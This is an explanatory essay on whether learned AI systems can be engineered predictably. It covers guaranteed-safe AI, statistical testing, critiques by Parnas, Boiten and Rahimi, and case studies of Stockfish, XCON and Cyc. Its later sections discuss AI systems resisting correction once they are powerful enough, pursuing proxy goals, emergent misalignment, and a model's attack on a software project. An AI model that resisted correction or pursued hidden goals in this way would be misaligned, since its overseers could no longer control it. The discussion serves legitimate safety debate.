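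For general-purpose systems, the main difficulty is defining the condition a monitor should enforce. A monitor can keep a chatbot from sending email, but no simple rule separates harmful advice from useful advice. If the developers use a second language model as the judge, they may catch more bad answers, but they lose the simplicity that made the monitor trustworthy.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious way to judge a system by the effects of its actions. They define a "guaranteed safe" AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability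 that it fails to.

Imagine an AI system that decides how much water to release from a reservoir each day. The world model might be:

tomorrow's level = today's level + inflow − release

with an inflow of between 0 and 3 metres a day. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100 metres. If today's level is 98, the verifier approves any release of at least 1 metre, because even the largest inflow then leaves the level at 100. If the gates can release 4 metres a day, an acceptable choice will always exist. Nobody has to predict what the system will choose or what the weather will be.

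Suppose a storm brings 5 metres of water on a day when the system releases only 1. The level reaches 102 and water flows over the dam, even though the proof is still valid.

The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, first, that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds with a probability of at least:

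(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a thousand steps, this is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million but only 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. The reply is sound, but it requires knowing ε, and people who failed to imagine the storm will probably have set ε too low.

Their second reply is that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because the system's knowledge might exist only in billions of parameters that nobody can read, and the verifier couldn't use that as a model. A guarantee also has to cover every plan the system might try, while an attacker needs only one that works.

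Third, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their best argument, because outsiders can then challenge the assumptions. It justifies writing the model down, but gives no reason to expect that the model will be good enough.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest defining a range of things people might do and proving the system safe for all of them, as with the range of inflows. But if a chatbot's user might do anything with an answer, almost no answer can be proved harmless. With a narrower range, more answers can be proved safe, but the range might leave out something a user actually does.

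The specification is also hard to get right. Releasing 4 metres of water may save the dam but flood a village, so the specification has to cover the village too. For a general assistant, the list of things to cover would never end, and people disagree about what counts as "harm" in borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a measurable stand-in for harm may fail once a capable system optimises against it. They reply that other approaches to safety also need a formal objective, that future AI can help to write and criticise specifications, and that narrower tasks are already feasible.

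The verifier has advanced the most of the three components since 2024, when Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of the expert work of writing proofs. The Riemann proof shows that AI can do this on an enormous scale. But mathematics doesn't need a world model, so this success doesn't help much with the storm or the village.

This uneven progress shows in the changing plans of Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme that Dalrymple originally led. Its funder, ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. The first part of the programme was to create a language for models and proofs, the second was to use AI to help experts model complex real-world systems and to train verifiable autonomous systems, and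 the third was to apply the results.

ARIA says in *Safeguarded AI* that it is no longer pursuing the second part as originally planned, has expanded the first, and has shifted the third towards cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now describes tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified products. Dalrymple has become an adviser to the programme. ARIA presents the change as a response to rapid AI progress, not as a retreat, but the work has moved towards software, where people can often write exact specifications, and away from the modelling that critics thought hardest.

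### Guarantees from testing

Where nobody can write a specification precise enough for a proof, people can still test a system many times and calculate how often it might fail. Suppose it fails with probability p on each test, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

After n tests without a failure, we want to rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance of less than 5 percent, the largest p we can't rule out satisfies:

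(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand tests without a failure therefore put an upper limit of about 0.3 percent on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. The same rule gives the 2.5 percent limit for Worden's 120 multiplications. If the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 percent.

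By the rule of three, if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the rate is probably below one per million miles, but a vehicle with exactly that rate would still have a 37 percent chance of completing a million miles without a failure.

Very low failure rates require an absurd amount of testing. The table applies the rule to hours of running:

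| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | about 340 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | about 340,000 years |

The last row matters because aviation regulators set targets of roughly that size for catastrophic failures. A thousand machines running in parallel would still need about 340 years, and a single failure during the test would increase the time required. If the developers retrain the network halfway through, they can't simply carry over the hours from the old version, because the retrained network may behave differently.

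Engineers can demonstrate a low failure rate sooner by combining components. If two independent components each fail in one hour out of 31,600, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours, and demonstrating the rate for each takes about 11 years of testing. But two networks trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs. Showing by tests alone that they fail together at most once in a billion hours would still take 3 billion hours.

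All of these figures depend on the tests being a fair sample of the situations the system will meet in use. The figures no longer hold if there is distribution shift, meaning that those situations differ from the ones tested. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people who drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them.

The error can be large. Suppose a delivery robot completes 30,000 summer trips without a failure, so the rule bounds its failure rate at one in 10,000. If it fails on one in ten trips in snow, and 5 percent of winter trips are in snow, then snow alone will make it fail on one winter trip in 200, which is 50 times the bound. More summer trips would not have revealed this problem.

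## Why do some engineers call this bad engineering, and what do others reply?

An engineer who tests a delivery robot all summer may know how often it fails without knowing why it works. Some software engineers think that building such a robot is bad engineering and that nobody should rely on it. Their objections concern different kinds of ignorance, so a good reply to one may not answer another.

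### Rules of thumb

David Parnas, a software engineering researcher, wrote in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a column in Communications of the ACM, that AI methods can lead to systems that are "untrustworthy and sometimes dangerous". He mainly criticized heuristics, which are rules of thumb based on experience but not supported by theory. He argued that people can use them safely because most of us stop when following a rule would be stupid, whereas a computer carries on. He regarded machine learning as heuristic too, since it can fail in unusual situations or learn from biased experience. He concluded, "We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works."

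Much of Parnas's evidence dates from the 1960s. Robert Dupchak, a graduate student, built a box that played penny matching, in which two players each choose heads or tails and one wins if the choices match. The box beat Parnas and his colleagues consistently, so they thought it must be very intelligent. In fact it recorded its opponent's past moves and played as if patterns in them would repeat, and anyone who knew this could beat it. Parnas also examined a 1967 thesis on a program that answered questions about drawings. The program worked in the author's demonstration, but Parnas repeatedly found inputs that made it fail. Herbert Simon, who had supervised the work, replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users".

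These stories are good reasons to distrust demonstrations, but weaker reasons to insist on knowing how a device works, since Parnas found the drawing program's faults just by trying it.

Parnas accepted some heuristics. He allowed a rule of thumb that only chooses among acceptable answers or decides the order in which to present them. If the toy robot's planner finds several equally short routes, it can safely prefer the one with the fewest turns. He also allowed a rule of thumb that speeds up a search, provided the search will still either find a solution or establish that none exists. Similarly, a chess program can guess which moves to examine first. Better guesses let it skip more of the tree and finish sooner, but the move it chooses has the same score either way.

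In the slides for a later talk, *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Parnas reduced this to one rule: use heuristics only when the correctness of the results does not depend on the correctness of the heuristic choices. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis satisfies this rule, because the Lean kernel would have rejected the proof if Claude had guessed wrongly. Deep Blue breaks it, because its choice of move depends on a rough formula for scoring positions, though Parnas considered game-playing programs harmless. A chatbot that gives medical advice also breaks it, and a wrong answer could hurt somebody. The rule therefore allows people to use search and learning only if they check the results before relying on them.

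It also assumes that somebody can say what a correct result is. Mao and Hong (2025), in *Developing a Grounded View of AI*, point out that engineers normally judge quality by comparing a product with its specification, but that nobody can define the expected output of an AI system for most real-world inputs. People often turn to learning for this reason, though this doesn't settle whether better-understood methods could do the same work.

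### Surprises in hand-written software

One reply to Parnas is that large hand-written programs surprise their authors too. Parnas had made this case himself in 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising the US government on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned defence against nuclear missiles. He wrote in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) that even the world's most competent programmers can't avoid serious bugs.

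He explained this by comparing software with older machines. In most traditional engineering, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can use mathematics to rule out surprises. Early digital machines lacked this property, but they had so few states that engineers could test every one. Computer hardware has far more states, but it consists largely of repeated small circuits, and engineers can test each kind exhaustively. Software has an enormous number of states and little repetition, and its output can jump when an input crosses a threshold.

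Programmers can make a program easier to understand by dividing it into small modules. But Parnas wrote that even well-structured systems cause surprises, because people can't grasp all the conditions that arise when the modules interact. He described programming as a trial-and-error craft in which companies release software once they find new errors at an acceptably low rate, not when they know it is correct.

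This reply shows that unpredictability is not unique to AI, but not that it is acceptable. Parnas concluded that nobody could trust the missile-defence software, which would have to work in its first real battle without a realistic test beforehand. He trusted heuristic programs even less than badly structured conventional ones. Programmers added a rule to them whenever they found a case the old rules didn't cover, so nobody could tell when the program would fail.

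Neural networks calculate scores that change continuously with their inputs, so by his 1985 argument they might seem easier to trust than ordinary software. But a small change in the input can still produce a large change in the output. If each of ten layers can triple a change, an input change of 0.001 can become an output change of about 59. Text also can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, since a user either types the word "not" or leaves it out.

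John McCarthy, another founder of AI research, objected to Parnas's conclusion in his notes *Computing for SDI* (1985), writing that "no law of computer science" prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. This is true, but Parnas's argument did not depend on such a law. Parnas said that the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, that large proofs are unreliable if only their authors read them, and that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for missile defence. Computer checking has largely answered his worry about unread proofs, as the Riemann proof shows, but it has not made specifications easier to write.

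### Systems without parts

Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University in Leicester, argues that using large neural networks for anything serious is irresponsible because programmers can't divide them into modules, as they can with hand-written software. His central objection is that the networks lack compositionality, the property that lets people understand a whole from the meanings of its parts and how they are joined.

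Suppose a robot with hand-written code has a distance sensor that is never wrong by more than 5 centimetres, and a rule that makes it turn whenever the reading is below 30. We can work out that it will always turn when an obstacle is less than 25 centimetres away, without testing the two parts together. If we fit a sensor accurate to 2 centimetres, the guaranteed distance becomes 28, and we don't have to check the turning rule again. Checking parts separately also takes fewer tests. Ten parts with 20 cases each need 200 tests, while testing every combination of those cases would take about 10 trillion.

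A learned robot may have no particular set of weights that measures distance, so engineers may be unable to test or replace that function separately. Boiten says that they can test only the whole network, which has too many possible inputs to try them all. If the network chooses its outputs partly at random, one correct answer does not show that it will usually answer correctly. Retraining it to fix one fault may introduce others. He calls AI safety "an intellectually dishonest enterprise" when all its techniques rely on testing.

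Some of this is overstated. Testers can ask a chatbot the same question many times, or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly, as Jones and colleagues did. Developers can also do regression testing, which Boiten calls impossible, by rerunning old tests on a new model to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. But they can't work out from the change which old tests they can safely skip. Relying on tests is not dishonest if developers present the results as failure rates rather than proof of correctness.

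Interpretability research weakens his claim that networks have no internal structure meaningfully related to what they do. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe an example in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In 2024, people noticed that chatbots often said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked inside a small Llama model as it made this mistake. Some of the strongest activity was in places associated with the September 11 attacks, with dates and with Bible verses. As a date or verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model gave the right answer.

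They had found a cause and corrected the error without retraining, which is much closer to ordinary debugging than Boiten's account suggests. But suppressing that activity might also make the model worse at comparing dates, and nobody has a full list of what else the activity does. Yudkowsky praised the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

The introduction to Wiblin's 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, suggests that detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would help people "muddle through" if they also used other methods. That would still miss about a fifth of what they were looking for. Networks have some meaningful parts, but engineers can't yet specify them well enough to build or certify a network from them.

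Modular design weakens a different part of Boiten's case. Engineers can't divide a large network into well-understood modules, but they can use the whole network as one module in a larger system. AlphaGo's networks guided a search through legal moves, and in the car example, a simple monitor could override the learned driver. Boiten accepts such uses if the rest of the system can reliably detect and manage the network's errors. He also accepts networks for tasks such as weather forecasting, where people expect probabilities, and thinks combining them with theorem provers could work. The Riemann proof is a good example of this. His objection is strongest for tasks such as giving open-ended advice, where no other component can reliably recognise a bad answer.

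Boiten believes that current generative AI is a dead end, and that exponential increases in training will make its output only modestly more plausible and not fundamentally more reliable. METR's time horizons suggest that he underestimated how capable these systems would become, though success on longer tasks does not provide the kind of guarantee he wants.

### Alchemy and steam engines

Some researchers who build learned systems have made a similar complaint about how people train them. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said that machine learning had become "alchemy" while accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that he acknowledged alchemists' real discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine. But learned systems were starting to affect healthcare and public debate, and he wanted society's systems to rest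 on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy".

Recht (2017), writing for them both in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, explained that researchers tend to adjust a model's design until their usual training method works with it. A method that reduces the training error faster may then do worse on test data, because the rest of the system was chosen to suit the old method. Engineers would like to improve the training method without worrying about the model's design, but in practice they can't separate the two.

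In some of Rahimi's examples, adding the same numbers in a different order led training to a very different result. In exact arithmetic the order makes no difference, but computers round off. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100, because it rounds down after each addition, while 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 comes to 101. In a weaker example, a change in rounding had ruined a training run by turning a setting of 0.999 into 1, which caused divisions by zero. Recht conceded that this was an ordinary software bug.

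He and Rahimi wanted controlled experiments that explain why a method works, instead of competitions for the best score. They were not asking researchers to slow down, and they were not mainly asking for more theorems. *Google AI Expert* describes a later proposal by Rahimi and several colleagues to remove parts of an algorithm one at a time and test whether it still works.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions almost always come before the theories that explain them, as the telescope preceded optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He also thought that demanding theory first had done real harm. Researchers had neglected neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, partly because nobody could guarantee that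 training would settle on a solution. He compared this neglect to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

The neglect of neural networks is a good reason not to reject a method just because nobody can explain it. But Rahimi and Recht asked for explanations of successful methods, not for people to stop using them. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* agrees with LeCun about practical work, but points out that someone who wants to understand the field may sensibly start with the parts they can already analyze.

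The steam engine is also a less comforting precedent than LeCun suggested. Steam boilers exploded even though engineers could test many of the engine's parts separately and, as Parnas explained, most traditional machines respond smoothly to small changes.

LeCun wrote that criticising machine-learning researchers for their lack of theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, a founder of thermodynamics. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, describes Watt differently in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a 1990s paper republished in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Watt had learned about latent heat from the chemist Joseph Black, and knew more scientists who studied heat than other early engine inventors did. He also opposed high-pressure steam because he thought it would cause explosions.

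After Watt's patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and their boilers blew up. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Engineers added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if a boiler overheated, but explosions became more frequent. Leveson says this was partly because engineers poorly understood how pressure built up and how corrosion weakened a boiler. They had also assumed that operators would run the engines sensibly, but operators had financial reasons to override the safety devices.

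The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia studied boiler explosions for six years, found errors in popular theories about them, and produced guidelines for safer designs. Rahimi and Recht wanted similarly careful experiments on a technology that people were already using. LeCun was right that steam engines came before thermodynamics, but thousands of people died while engineers were still learning why boilers exploded.

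Leveson recommended simple designs that grow more complex only as engineers gain experience, not a ban on computers in dangerous work. The software for one Canadian nuclear shutdown system had about 6,000 lines, few enough for its makers to check it mathematically as well as test it. A British system had 100,000 lines, too many for mathematical checks. Some unpredictability in hand-written software therefore results from choices that engineers could have made differently.

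*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) takes LeCun's position further, arguing that in complex systems practice has to come before theory and "may permanently outpace it". Steam engines don't support the second claim, since engineers eventually understood boilers well enough to make them much safer. Language models may be different, but a few years without a theory is weak evidence that one will never come.

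### How far the theory has come

In the exchange that followed his reply, LeCun doubted that there would ever be simple theorems about neural networks. Synced reports that he compared them to the three-body problem, the problem of predicting how three objects move under each other's gravity, which has no simple general formula. But astronomers can still calculate where the planets will be, so a theory can be useful without such a formula.

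Nine years after Rahimi's speech, theory still lags far behind practice. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is optimistic about the future, but calls present understanding "primitive" and says theory has little role in everyday work. It expects progress to come from a "mechanics" of learning, an account of how training unfolds that can explain and predict what real networks do. Much of the earlier theory dealt instead with what was mathematically possible.

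In very simple models, researchers can already calculate how training will unfold. Suppose two parameters each start 1 unit from their best values, and each round of training removes 10 percent of the remaining distance for one and 0.1 percent for the other. After 50 rounds, the faster parameter is about 0.005 units from its best value and the slower one is about 0.95 units away. Such a model learns one feature of its data almost completely before it makes much progress on the other.

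Something that looks similar happens in OpenFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Early in training, its predictions resemble flattened versions of its final ones, as if it were learning the dimensions of space one at a time. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research into how training unfolds, lists this as an open problem because it is unclear which existing theory explains it. In reply to people who think that experiments, standard tests and later repairs are enough, the paper grants that engineering has made real advances but calls them fragile without a better scientific basis.

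### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that AI development is closer to alchemy than to science (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). But they are more concerned with what a trained system will aim at than with why training works. They describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". They compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will lead to its behaviour (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Deep Blue's engineers, by contrast, could have explained what every number in the program meant.

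Many people who build or study these systems agree that they are grown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with saying that generative AI systems are grown more than built. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the researcher Martin Wattenberg compares them to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works. But the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US and British authorities that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, one of its partners later acknowledged that this was untrue.

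The main dispute is over what follows from growing a system. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI system "wants" an outcome if its choices reliably lead toward it, as a chess program's choices lead toward winning. They argue that training rewards behaviour, and that many different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but people ended up craving ice cream. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares predicts that AI systems will likewise end up pursuing things that were only correlated with success in training. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* says the basic problem is that we don't yet really understand how to give an AI system specific goals.

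Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject this argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their objections deserve an answer. They point out that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite looks human, not alien. For example, when the chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", it was imitating a real person.

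The experiments on emergent misalignment partly support them, since GPT-4o seems to have learned the villainous behaviour from human writing. But those results surprised other researchers, so behaviour can be human-like without being easy to predict. A commenter on the essay added that human-like aims would not necessarily be safe, because a superintelligent person with selfish preferences could also cause a disaster.

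Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution, arguing that "you do get what you train for." Evolution can shape behaviour only through genes, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a network directly, which they consider more like how a person learns. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

This is a good objection to the analogy, but direct control over the parameters doesn't determine what a system will do in new situations. Training adjusted both of the toy robot's weights directly, and one version still drove into the pale sofa. We can predict what the child will believe partly because we have long experience of how children learn, and nobody has comparable experience with each new kind of network.

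Their argument from repeated testing and correction is more persuasive. They argue that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, observed problems and fixed them. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, devise tests and make changes. OpenAI's forecasts from simulated releases suggest that developers are also getting better at finding problems before release.

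Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a correction may work on a system too weak to resist it but fail on one that could defeat humanity. Soares compares this to making a man mock dictator of a town to test whether he would be a good dictator of the country. He may behave well while the townspeople can still beat him up, but that is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Kraus objects that they don't explain why there should be such a sharp division between systems that are safe to study and systems powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period when people can learn from the failures of AI systems that can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world. A commenter on Soares's post made a similar point about the Wright brothers, who worked out how to steer an aircraft only after they had built a glider good enough to experiment with.

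Mythos 5's attack on a real software project looks like a failure from this intermediate period. AISI tightened its controls afterwards, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but the researchers who investigated did not determine the model's goal.

### Actions and criteria

Someone can be unsure which action a system will take, or unsure what criterion it uses to choose. Yudkowsky has long accepted uncertainty about actions. In his example of the drive to the airport, knowing the driver's destination was enough.

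If we know the criterion a planner uses, we can predict something about its choice without knowing exactly what it will do. The toy robot's planner chooses the shortest route to the dock. If we find a 14-move route by hand, we know the planner's route will have 14 moves or fewer, even if we don't know where it goes. Suppose somebody instead trains a planner on rooms where the shortest route always runs along a wall. It may learn to choose short routes or to follow walls, and we couldn't tell which by watching it in those rooms. In a room where following the wall takes longer, we could no longer predict anything about its choice from a 14-move route we had found.

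Parnas's 1985 argument is about predicting a program's actions. Programmers may have written every rule and still not know what the program will do when its parts interact. Most of Boiten's charges are also about actions. He worries about untested inputs and repairs with side effects, which would be problems even if everyone knew the network's criterion. His complaint that networks contain no explicit model of knowledge goes further, because without such a model the criterion is also hard to find.

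In 2017 Parnas wanted a clear standard for a correct result and a demonstration that the program would meet it. He was not asking to know every action, since both uses of heuristics he accepted leave some of the program's choices open. His criticism is therefore partly about the standard for correctness. He explained in *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, a later exchange of letters, that he was concerned about untrustworthy programs without solid mathematical models behind them. He was not worried that machines would develop aims of their own.

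Rahimi's criticism was about the training process, mostly about why methods perform well or badly. But training also produces the criterion a learned system uses to choose, so engineers can't work out what that criterion will be without a better theory of training. Yudkowsky and Soares's criticism is entirely about this criterion.

The replies about buggy software and steam engines show that people have often used machines whose behaviour they couldn't fully foresee. But these replies don't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because a boiler doesn't choose anything, and a payroll system's programmers can look up the rules it follows. Barnett and colleagues do answer Yudkowsky and Soares, claiming that the training data largely determine what a system will care about. The experiments with insecure code and owl-loving models are evidence against the simplest version of that claim, because nobody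 reading the data would have guessed the results.

Being unable to predict a network's next action would matter much less if researchers could read its criterion as easily as Deep Blue's programmers could read theirs. They would still have to decide whether the criterion was good. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory bankrupted its owner by maximising output, even though he knew that was its criterion.

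## Could the same abilities have been built in a predictable way?

Whether it is bad engineering to build a system with an unreadable criterion depends partly on what else the engineers could have built. If a readable program would have done the job equally well, they lost some foresight for no benefit. People can argue about whether that loss was justified when the readable program would have done worse. Parnas believed that conventional methods do better, which we can test by comparing methods on the same task. The chess engine Stockfish is an unusually good test because its developers have used both readable and unreadable scoring in the same program.

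### Two ways to score a chess position

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers maintain. Like Deep Blue, it searches a game tree and scores the positions where the search stops. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), it scored them with a hand-written formula from its first release in 2008 until version 12 in 2020.

Debian, an operating-system project, hosts a copy of the code from 2020, and a chess player could follow much of it. The program adds 48 points, in its own units, for a rook on a file (a column of squares) with no pawns in the middle game, and 27 in the endgame. It subtracts 55 points in the middle game and 13 in the endgame if a rook is hemmed in by its own king and has three or fewer squares to move to. It doubles that penalty if the king can no longer castle.

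The numbers were harder to explain than the rules. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes writing such formulas as tedious trial and error, and Stockfish's developers tuned theirs by playing huge numbers of test games. A developer could explain why an open file is good for a rook, but could probably justify scoring it 48 points instead of 45 only by saying that 48 had done well in tests.

In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network of a type called NNUE, which had been invented two years earlier for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs describe where the pieces stand, and a move changes only a few of them, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that the network learned to predict the score the hand-written formula would give after a moderately deep search. Samuel's checkers program had learned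 in much the same way.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 fast games between the two kinds of scoring. The network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, which gave it 63 percent of the points, or an advantage of about 93 Elo. In 40,000 longer games on more processors, its advantage was about 89 Elo. The network did this even though it takes longer to score a position, which typically halves the number of positions the program can search each second.

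The developers kept the old formula at first. *Stockfish NNUE*, a page from a chess programming wiki, describes a hybrid they adopted the same month. It used the network when the two sides had roughly equal material and the quicker old formula otherwise, which gained about another 20 Elo. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that version 12 was about 130 Elo stronger than version 11, but that figure includes gains from other improvements.

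By 2023 the formula made up roughly a quarter of the code and added only about 2 Elo, so the developers removed it. In their explanation, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they also wrote that they had hoped the old code would give them ideas for new network inputs or search improvements, but it hadn't.

Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* says that the old scoring formula was about 250 Elo weaker. At that difference, the network would score about 81 points in 100 games. This probably overstates how much playing strength is lost by using a readable formula, because the developers stopped improving the formula in 2020 but kept improving the networks. The 2020 match is a fairer comparison, though it doesn't account for the possibility that networks are easier to improve.

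The drawback of a predictable design also depends on what the program is for. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user estimated that version 16 with its network removed was still among the top 14 or 15 engines. A program that strong would beat any human player, so the readable formula was enough for that purpose, though winning computer championships required the network.

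### What the developers could no longer read

Stockfish's moves were no easier to predict before 2020. Its developers could not have beaten it with either kind of scoring, so the imitation argument applies to both versions. They did lose the ability to see why the program preferred one position to another.

In June 2021, while both kinds of scoring were still in the program, the developer Tomasz Sobczyk improved a command that displays them side by side. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) preserves his example, a position in which Black has an extra pawn. The hand-written formula divided its score into 13 named terms. These are its middle-game values, in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White:

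| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 |
| Mobility (how freely the pieces can move) | +0.83 |
| Passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) | −0.79 |
| Threats | −0.46 |
| Space | +0.37 |
| Eight other terms | −0.26 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | −1.03 |

The formula combined these with a second set of values for the endgame and put White a pawn behind. The network put White 1.54 pawns ahead. Its score had only two parts, −0.57 for material and +2.12 for everything else, labelled "positional". A player who disagreed with the formula could say that it exaggerated the danger from Black's passed pawns, but nobody could object to the 2.12 in a similar way because it doesn't divide into named parts.

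Sobczyk's command offered a partial substitute. It removed each piece from the board in turn, had the network score the position again, and reported the difference as that piece's value. One of Black's bishops came out at 1.62 pawns and the other at 3.32. These values are useful, but together they add up to about 16 pawns in White's favour rather than the network's score of 1.54, because each piece's value depends on the others. They come from an experiment on the network and don't show how it reached its score.

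Switching to a network also changed how developers fix mistakes. If the old program scored trapped rooks badly, a developer could change the 55 and test the result. With a network, the developer has to change the inputs or the training and hope that the new version scores trapped rooks better without getting worse at something else.

Stockfish still uses people's knowledge of chess. Version 18 gave the network extra inputs that show which pieces are under threat. Version 19 removed some of these as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. The developers report a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18, partly from better training. They now choose the network's inputs, and training on hundreds of billions of positions determines how much each input counts.

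*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used the old formula's terms, taken from Stockfish 8, as a list of human concepts and looked for them inside the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself.

### Expert systems

In the 1970s and 80s, researchers and companies also tried hand-written rules on problems less clearly defined than chess, which has exact rules and a clear winner. They built expert systems, which apply if-then rules gathered from specialists.

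One of the most successful was XCON, which worked out the components needed for a customer's order from the computer manufacturer DEC. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, DEC had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for this. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and was thought to be saving the company $25 million a year.

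XCON's success made it increasingly difficult to change, although it still performed satisfactorily. Soloway and colleagues (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. Each rule was readable on its own, but a rule in such a system acts when its conditions match facts that other rules have recorded, so anyone changing one rule had to consider which others might then act differently. DEC developed a new rule language and began rewriting the system in it.

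XCON therefore supports part of Parnas's case, because people wrote useful rules for a difficult task without machine learning. It also supports Minsky's warning that a program becomes harder to predict as people patch it.

### Cyc

Cyc was a much more ambitious attempt. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to write down common sense so that a computer could reason with it. By the time of Lenat's *CYC* (1995), his team had spent a person-century on the project and written about a million statements. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus put the totals at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of statements.

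The team found much of this knowledge by looking at what writers leave out. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that the wet head is the horse's. The team would record that horses have heads and barns don't, then look for the most general version that is still normally true, such as "animals have heads". General rules saved work. Cyc would have needed about a hundred million separate rules to tell 10,000 kinds of living thing apart, but the team wrote one rule about the biological classification of species instead.

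Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and where each fact came from. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc found a possible case of insider dealing. An organisation chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other. An investigator could read that rule and decide whether to believe it.

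This is a great advantage over a chatbot, but it helps more with explaining Cyc's conclusions than with predicting them. Lenat and Marcus write that a single step of reasoning could produce tens of billions of new conclusions from what Cyc already contains, which is too many for anyone to read in advance. Most of Cyc's rules are also only usually true, so small chances of error add up over the hundred-step arguments it often produces.

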